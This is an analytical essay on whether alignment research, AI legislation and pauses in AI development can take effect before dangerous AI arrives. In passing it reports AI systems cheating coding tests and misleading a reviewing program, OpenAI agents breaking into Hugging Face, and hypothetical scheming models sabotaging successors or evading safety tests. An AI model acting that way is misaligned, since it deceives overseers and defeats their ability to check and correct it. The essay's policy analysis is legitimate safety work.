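| Long plan, ten times as fast | 14.4 months | none | 12 months | 2.4 months late |
| Shorter plan, today's pace | 8 years | 1 year | 10 years | 1 year early |
| Shorter plan, ten times as fast | 9.6 months | 1 year | 12 months | 9.6 months late |

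The long plan needs twelve years' worth of alignment research, so it finishes too late at either speed. Even if AI does ten years' worth in the first year, dangerous AI arrives before the remaining two years' worth is done.

The shorter plan would have been ready in time without the speed-up, but with it the plan is late. AI can speed up the research, but in this case it doesn't shorten the year that companies need to test the method and put it into use. By then only that year remains, so even instant research would be too late.

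The best reply is that AI doesn't have to speed up alignment and capabilities research equally. Developers decide what their AI systems work on, and a fairly small preference for alignment might be enough. If capabilities research becomes ten times as fast, the long plan succeeds as long as alignment research becomes more than twelve times as fast. Capabilities research may also have to wait for new data centres, while Chen and colleagues tested each method in half an hour on one processor.

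But AI could easily speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues worry that the most important alignment failures may appear only after an AI system has worked alone for days, which would make each experiment take longer, while feedback on capabilities stays easy to get. Carlsmith, replying to readers, agrees that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, and therefore thinks restraint in building more capable AI is extremely important even if AI can do alignment research. And if companies can make AI more capable just by aiming for higher scores, the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found would slow alignment research more than capabilities research.

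Companies also have to choose to spend their resources this way. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, and the computing power allocated to training experiments on such models fell by a further 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to training experiments on other models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown as it published its figures on faster research.

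### Trusting the AI that does the research

Developers would have to rely on an AI system's alignment research before they knew how to align AI. A scheming system could sabotage the work, perhaps by leaving a flaw in the training method for its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that honest mistakes could be enough to cause a disaster. If developers train an AI system on what human reviewers approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers won't think to look for. In most sciences, somebody eventually notices when a result is wrong, but in alignment the first sign of an error could be the release of a system that nobody can stop.

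Some of their examples come from existing models. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' study, where the tasks were much less hopeless, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI researcher resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. Still, these systems weren't trying hard to avoid being caught, and nobody can count the cases of cheating that the monitor missed.

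AI can also produce a lot of evidence that is weaker than it looks. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new system is safe, and each would miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on a theory that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and are worthless if it is, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 5%. Copies of one AI model share their training, so they are especially likely to rely on the same theory.

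A supporter of the proposal can reply that the first AI researchers would need far less trust than a superintelligence would. They would be too weak to defeat careful monitoring, and they could be restricted to work that people know how to check. Each system would then only have to establish that a slightly more capable successor can be trusted. This reply seems right for the early steps and for experiments with clear results.

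The argument is less convincing for conceptual work and for a long series of steps. If each generation of AI systems has a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that five in a row do so is about 77%.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for work that people can't reliably judge. Developers could train it on similar work that they can judge, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a method called debate, for example, two AI systems argue until they narrow their disagreement to a single point, which a person then judges. But it isn't clear when a skill carries over, and the case for a system's safety may rest on many related pieces of evidence that are hard to judge separately. So the proposal to have AI do the missing research depends on some of that same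 research.

### Steps that more researchers can't skip

Running more copies of an AI researcher won't speed up work whose steps have to be done in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

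In Soares's toy model, some alignment research came in chunks that each took 25 years, no matter how many people worked on them. Ten AI researchers thinking at human speed would still need 25 years to finish one chunk. A single AI researcher thinking ten times as fast would need two and a half years if the work is all thinking. If half of the 25 years is spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, it would need almost 14 years.

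AI systems doing research also need to try different approaches from one another. Trammell thinks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and that copies of today's models are far too alike. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. If a problem needs an unusual idea, a thousand such similar copies may be little more useful than one.

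The best reply is that AI can also change how much work people can do in parallel. Copies of an AI system can share code and results without years of training, and a good simulator would let the robot engineers test many changes at once. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination and thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones. After that, if these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, research can keep accelerating. If they improve much more slowly, research may settle at a faster but steady pace.

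Trammell's argument is mainly about AI capabilities, so the same limit could delay dangerous AI and give alignment research more time. This helps alignment only if making AI more capable requires at least as many sequential steps as alignment does. If Soares is right that alignment still needs decades of sequential work, and reaching AGI needs little of it, adding AI researchers will speed up the arrival of dangerous AI much more than it speeds up alignment research.

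Researchers could measure part of this now. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and seeing when the extra agents start to repeat one another's work. He proposes using a problem in training efficiency, but running the same experiment on an alignment problem too would show whether extra agents stop helping at the same point in both kinds of research.

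## Can laws take effect in time?

A law goes through several stages before it changes what an AI company does. For parts of the European Union's AI Act, those stages will have taken more than seven years. A plan that depends on new law may therefore not be quicker than one that depends on new science, even though governments already know how to make laws.

### The stages of a law

A law begins as a proposal, which a legislature amends and passes. The law then enters into force, though many of its duties may apply only months or years later. Officials and standards bodies write the technical detail that companies need to comply. Finally, a regulator checks companies and penalises those that break the rules.

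The time it takes to propose and pass a law counts as completion time, because until the law passes there is nothing to put into effect. The wait before its duties apply counts as lead time, and so does the time a regulator takes to act. The time spent writing technical standards is harder to classify. It counts as completion time if companies can't tell what the law requires without the standards, because the plan isn't yet worked out well enough to put into effect. Otherwise it looks like lead time, since standards bodies usually write standards after a law has passed.

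Legislators can shorten a grace period by changing a date in the bill, but if a standard doesn't exist yet, engineers still have to write it.

### How long recent laws took

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. It entered into force that August. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

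That figure may make the EU look slower than it was. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them later, largely because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Counting from that release, the EU took three years and eight months. The shorter figure is the better guide when legislators are already considering a suitable bill, and the longer one when they are starting from nothing.

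The Act's "high-risk" rules are taking longer still. They cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and many were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Legal 500 reports that the official reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. The law firm Garrigues notes that the EU published the postponement on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

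These rules would do little about dangerous AI, but they show that standards can delay a law even for fairly ordinary products, such as software that ranks job applicants.

American states have moved faster. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. From January 2027, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in May 2026, and its governor signed it in July. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but the audits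 and safety framework duties start a year later.

| Rule | Legislature passed it | Applies from | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, fines for providers of general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2026 | 26 months |
| EU, listed high-risk uses | June 2024 | December 2027 | 42 months |
| EU, high-risk products | June 2024 | August 2028 | 50 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | June 2025 | January 2027 | 19 months |
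| Illinois, first duties | May 2026 | January 2027 | 7 months |
| Illinois, independent audits | May 2026 | January 2028 | 19 months |

Illinois had the advantage of legislating after two other states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that much of SB 315 follows the earlier laws in California and New York. Copying saves time, but only for measures that someone else has already worked out.

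If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, the first Illinois audit will probably begin after AI has taken over AI research. Toby Ord's median is 2038, at least nine years after every rule in the table takes effect.

A law that nobody has proposed yet is less likely to take effect in time. If a government proposed one in December 2026 and took as long as the EU did to gain the power to issue fines, it could not fine anyone until March 2032. Even Ord's fairly long timelines give about a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive before then.

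### After the start date

A regulator with new powers still needs staff to use them. The EU can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

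Three weeks later, on 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter urging the EU to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

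Three weeks is quick for a regulator. The steps after the first letter would be slower, and nobody knows how long they would take because the EU hasn't yet gone through them.

A long wait also gives opponents time to weaken a law before it takes effect, so planners cannot assume a law is settled once it passes. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

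Other bills never pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Looking only at laws that passed therefore makes legislation seem faster and more reliable than it is. The Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again. He also opposes a federal proposal to block state AI laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

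### Voluntary commitments and executive action

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditing.

The accord has a much shorter timetable than any of the laws. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. If they meet the first deadline, the auditors will be in place about three months after the signing and a year before Illinois requires any.

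This approach is fast, but nobody can make the companies comply. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test. A company could hire an auditor on time, show it very little, and still claim to have kept its word. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team was similarly vague.

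Illinois can at least go to court, but its penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a first fine would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with the EU's 3%.

The accord may still speed up later laws. If the companies' auditors spend 2027 finding out what is worth testing, Illinois could use what they learn. The accord could also delay those laws, if legislators decide that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

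A president can also act alone. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due within 120 days, by the start of February 2027, but would still be several steps away from changing how anyone trains a model.

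Executive action is easy to undo. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. Executive action also has legal limits. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but EPIC's director argues that a president has no authority to abolish them.

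Governments move fastest when they already have the powers they need. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the listing came 25 days after a newspaper report about a former Megaspeed executive set off a scandal. The department needed no new law, but it had already been investigating the company for months, so the true response time was longer than 25 days.

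### Laws passed after a shock

The reader who objected that the short-timeline plan leaves governments out thought the US government might react abruptly, as it had before. ChatGPT had led to a large and unexpected increase in its involvement with AI. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had recently voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. An AI accident or a convincing demonstration could have a similar effect, and Trump is harder to predict than most presidents. The reader concluded that people should be very uncertain about what the government will do, and that some should plan for a world where it takes the lead.

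Both laws passed quickly. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. In 2024, the TikTok bill became law seven weeks after it was introduced.

Both laws also show the problems that can follow such speed. Congress had little time to examine the Patriot Act, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had stretched one section far beyond its meaning to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The TikTok ban took effect in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. A planner who counted only the seven weeks before the ban was signed would have missed most of the delay.

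The Patriot Act passed quickly partly because officials had wanted many of its powers for years and had proposals ready. People who want a good emergency AI law could therefore do much of the drafting now rather than after a crisis, when there would be less time.

One recent shock is a partial test of how quickly Congress responds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on developers' safety practices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of them published an outline of a rewritten version in November, but not the full text. More than four months after the attack, Congress had passed no law in response. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce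 theirs.

This counts against relying on a shock, but not very strongly. The attack killed nobody, whereas the attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Since the attack, the Democrats have also won both the House and the Senate, in November 2026. In early 2025, one writer on AI strategy had given them a 20% chance of winning the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are too few to override a veto, so a new law would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

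A shock large enough to produce a law in 45 days may also be too large to recover from. A plan that relies on emergency legislation therefore depends on a disaster that happens early enough and is large enough to prompt a law, but small enough to recover from.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Governments that don't wait for a disaster have to act on weaker evidence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. Rules made early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may have no time left to protect anyone.

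In 2021, the EU drafted detailed rules for software that sorts job applicants but left out the general-purpose models that now worry it most. The early start still helped, because negotiators could add those models to a bill already in progress. Starting a new bill in 2023 would probably have taken longer.

The deadline argument favours acting early, because legislators can usually correct a premature law but can't make up for one that comes after an irreversible catastrophe. The EU, for example, took only about eight months to propose and pass the amendments that postponed its high-risk rules. The case for waiting is that bad rules use up political support and may discourage better ones, and that delaying useful technology also harms people. These drawbacks are real, and they matter more to someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away.

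### Rules that start at a defined capability

Legislatures can reduce the dilemma by passing a law now whose strict duties begin only when AI reaches a defined capability. For example, a law might require a secure facility and government testing for any model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without help. Companies would not pay for these measures unless a model reached that capability. By then the law would already have passed, so most of the completion time would be over and only lead time would remain.

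A law whose duties begin when a model reaches a trigger works only if enough time remains before dangerous AI arrives. In that time, testers have to establish that the model has reached the trigger, and companies and regulators then have to carry out the duties.

Suppose that dangerous AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and that the trigger is a 20-hour task. Task length has to double three times to get from the trigger to dangerous AI. If each doubling takes four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in April, w is twelve months. If testing then takes two months and the new duties take six to have an effect, the rule works with four months to spare.

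If AI has begun to speed up its own development and each doubling takes two months, the warning shrinks to six months and the rule takes effect two months too late. To get the four spare months back, the legislature would have to set the trigger six doublings before dangerous AI, at tasks that take two and a half hours. Today's systems can already do tasks of that length. So if progress might accelerate, a safe trigger has to be so low that it may as well be a duty that applies now, and the legislature would again be acting on weak evidence.

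According to Lau and colleagues, the rewritten FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Monitoring this is sensible, but if the audits begin only once it is happening, they will start when there may be the least time left to act.

Most existing rules apply above a set threshold of computing power. New York's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same figure. A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, which gives more warning than any test of a finished model. But computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. New York closes one gap by counting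 the computing power a developer uses to modify a model after its original training, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

A requirement triggered by a model's release could also come too late, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. New York requires large developers to submit summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. A risk that appears just after one deadline could therefore go unreported for three months, half the warning time in the faster case above, unless it caused an incident that the company had to report sooner.

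### Laws that need a method of proving safety

Governments could also ban the release of a model until its developer shows that it is safe. They then wouldn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, but somebody would still need a way to show that it is safe.

Laws can take effect in time to address some harms. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) says that the safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Testers can check this by asking a system for the images thousands of times and counting how often it produces them. The ban took effect a little over four months after the Omnibus entered into force, although the Commission was still taking comments on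 its guidelines.

Testers can't check for scheming this way, because a scheming system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Verifying a model's reasoning, or checking it against a general definition of safety, would require some of the missing science. A regulator enforcing a proof-of-safety law today would have to either reject every sufficiently capable model, which would effectively halt their development, or accept weak evidence. The second seems more likely under commercial pressure.

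A law requiring companies to use research results can have no effect until the research is finished. In the earlier worked example, the research had a 33% chance of being ready in time. If a legislature passed such a law within two and a half years, the chance would still be 33%, because in every case where the law could matter, it would already be in place when the research was finished. The law would still help by making companies more likely to adopt a method once somebody finds one.

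Rules on incident reports, whistleblowers, security and published safety plans don't require such a discovery, which is partly why three states could pass them so quickly. They give officials information that someone must then act on. A company might report within 72 hours that a model had tried to escape its control, but if the state can only fine the company for breaking the reporting rules, the report won't stop the model. The lead time of a reporting law therefore includes the time it takes someone with the power to intervene to read the report, believe it and decide what to do.

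## Can the arrival of dangerous AI be postponed?

Delaying dangerous AI by a year would give every unfinished plan another year. It would help researchers looking for a theory of goals, engineers writing verified software and officials setting up a regulator, and nobody would have to guess in advance which of them would succeed. In the worked example, a year's delay added only about four percentage points to the plan's readiness, but it would help the other plans too.

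Only delay adds time for work that must be done in sequence. In Soares's toy model, no budget could make up for the two years that the plan lost, but a two-year postponement would.

Postponing AI is itself a plan, with a completion time, a lead time and a deadline. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and an international halt would take three and a half years to negotiate and set up. The halt would come six months too late. If the United States first adopted a slowdown that delayed dangerous AI by eight months, the halt would be ready two months early. A short delay can therefore matter much more if it gives a longer one time to take effect than if nothing follows it.

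### How much time would each proposal gain?

The training pauses companies have announced so far are short. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has since delayed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

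A six-week pause in training postpones dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because the company's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and the delayed model benefits from them. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses his group's model to estimate that a delay like Anthropic's pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

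Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The rule slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the wait almost comically short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

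Even twelve weeks is probably an overestimate, because older models can keep working during each wait. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule, if kept up while AI takes over AI research, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a waiting period for every frontier developer of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland expects this to delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress hasn't passed such a rule, and Illinois, which moved fast, still took seven months from passing its law to applying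 the first duties.

These are small steps towards a larger goal that Amodei (2026) set in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment work. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

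Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has already agreed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Some forms of agreement between competing companies are legally difficult without government support, so the second step also depends partly on governments.

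Two other proposals aim for a much longer delay. *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, describes a scenario that they recommend but don't predict, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a worldwide halt until developers can proceed safely. Its four lead authors all work at MIRI.

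| Proposal | Who has to act | Time gained | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | One company | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | One company | 2–4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | US Congress | 2–5 months | Lifland |
| The US pauses alone | US government | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| Pacing the frontier | US companies and government, then other countries | 1–2 years (a goal) | Amodei |
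| The US and China halt, without enforcing it elsewhere | Both governments | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
| *AI 2040* | US and Chinese governments | 10 years | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Worldwide halt | Nearly every country | Potentially decades | Scher and colleagues |

The figures measure slightly different things. Lifland's are delays to particular milestones, while the two for partial halts are the time until the next developer catches up with the current frontier. Still, the proposals that are easiest to adopt gain the least time. A company can adopt a 14-day wait tomorrow, but it gains only a few weeks. The proposals that gain the most time need the most parties to agree, so they will probably take the longest to put into effect.

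### How much time is enough?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed because they disagree about where the risk comes from. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a belief that well-run, moderately cautious companies can keep AI acceptably safe. If that is right, a year or two could be plenty, because better testing, monitoring and computer security mostly need staff and attention.

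Lifland doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He is more likely to be right if alignment depends on the kind of missing science described earlier.

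A third researcher has put numbers on what the time might be worth. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of political will:

- Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B has one to three years, which the US government secures.
- Plan C has the two to nine months by which the leading company is ahead.
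- Plan D has a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and little support from management.
- Plan E has almost no dedicated effort at all.

Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The difference of 68 percentage points reflects more than the value of ten years. A world that could agree on Plan A would also spend more on safety and be more careful, so it would use each year better. The companies in Plan E might achieve little even if they were given ten years. The figures are also one person's judgement, and no experiment could check them.

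Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which allow months at most. This is consistent with thinking that Plan A, which allows ten years, would be far better. If the political will for Plan A is unlikely to appear, modestly improving a likely situation may prevent more harm than slightly raising the chance of the ideal one. He later helped write *AI 2040*, so he evidently also thinks the ideal is worth describing in detail.

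### What would a worldwide halt need?

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in New York's law. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ban would rule out training models like DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download and which took roughly four and five times the limit to train.

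Countries would not trust one another to obey, so most of the proposal is about checking that they do. Advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips using sales records, power use and tips from whistleblowers, and factories would report new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

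Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips are doing, since the agreement would still let people run existing models. Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually do some of this checking, but engineers have not yet developed ones that resist tampering. Remote checks are also at an early stage. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access. This would let a halt begin before the technology is finished, but it would require many trained people and governments willing to let foreigners into their data centres.

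Their paper doesn't estimate how long it would take to find the chips, recruit the inspectors or develop the mechanisms. This is a serious gap, because Scher and colleagues want the halt in place before anyone trains AI that can automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive checks. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can automate AI research in 2027. If they are right, governments have about a year at most to negotiate the halt and start enforcing it. The EU needed 26 months just to go from passing its AI Act to being able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

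The halt also becomes harder to enforce over time. As researchers improve their methods, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. After three years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than a month. After a little over four years, training that model would take only 10^22 operations, and nobody would have to report it.

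The computing required can also fall in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. So Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, which is the most controversial part of their plan. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Even so, inspectors would find it harder to detect new research ideas than to count chips.

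A government could also misuse the power the plan gives it to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. Their plan keeps existing chips so that people can continue using current AI, but this means a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but fewer governments would agree to such a plan.

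In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments respond to the same danger by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also rely partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy computing hardware, modelled on nuclear deterrence. Making all research public would reduce a secret project's advantage, but it would also give anyone tempted to cheat better methods to start with.

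### Would governments agree?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

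In September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit what anyone may train, but Scher and colleagues would start with measures like it. They expect a full agreement to grow out of smaller ones that build confidence, as arms control treaties have.

Congress may become more willing to act once the Democrats take over in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar already have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams). If it became law and no other country followed, the bill might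 postpone superintelligent AI by only the six months or so that China needs to catch up.

The usual objection to acting first is that a country or company that stops alone can postpone dangerous AI only by roughly its lead over the next developer, and then loses that lead. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly for this reason, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead while slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

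Protecting the lead could gain more than six months, because a rival that has been learning from American models would have to make more of its own discoveries. But protecting the lead may make an agreement harder to reach, because China has less reason to join a slowdown if the United States is openly using the slowdown to stay ahead.

Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. This risks several months of the American lead for a chance to gain many years. It makes sense if a year or two isn't enough to solve alignment, because the lead would then be too short anyway.

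### What does delay cost?

A delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. About 60 million people die each year, and superintelligence might find cures for much of what kills them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction risk from AI a subject of academic study, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026).

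In his simplest model, Bostrom considers only whether superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today. For example, a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years averages out to 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 that a middle-aged person might otherwise expect. By this measure alone, even a 97% risk of death could be worth taking. Bostrom doesn't call such a risk acceptable, and his later models also account for factors such as the diminishing value of very long lives.

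Whether to postpone superintelligence depends on how much each year of waiting reduces the risk, which a comparison between building it now and never building it can't show. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay would then be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

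By the same calculation, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. The gap between Greenblatt's Plans A and E is 68 points, so the delay would save more lives than it would lose even if only an eighth of that gap came from the extra time. Someone who thinks the risk is only 5% could not reach the same conclusion, because the delay could remove at most five points.

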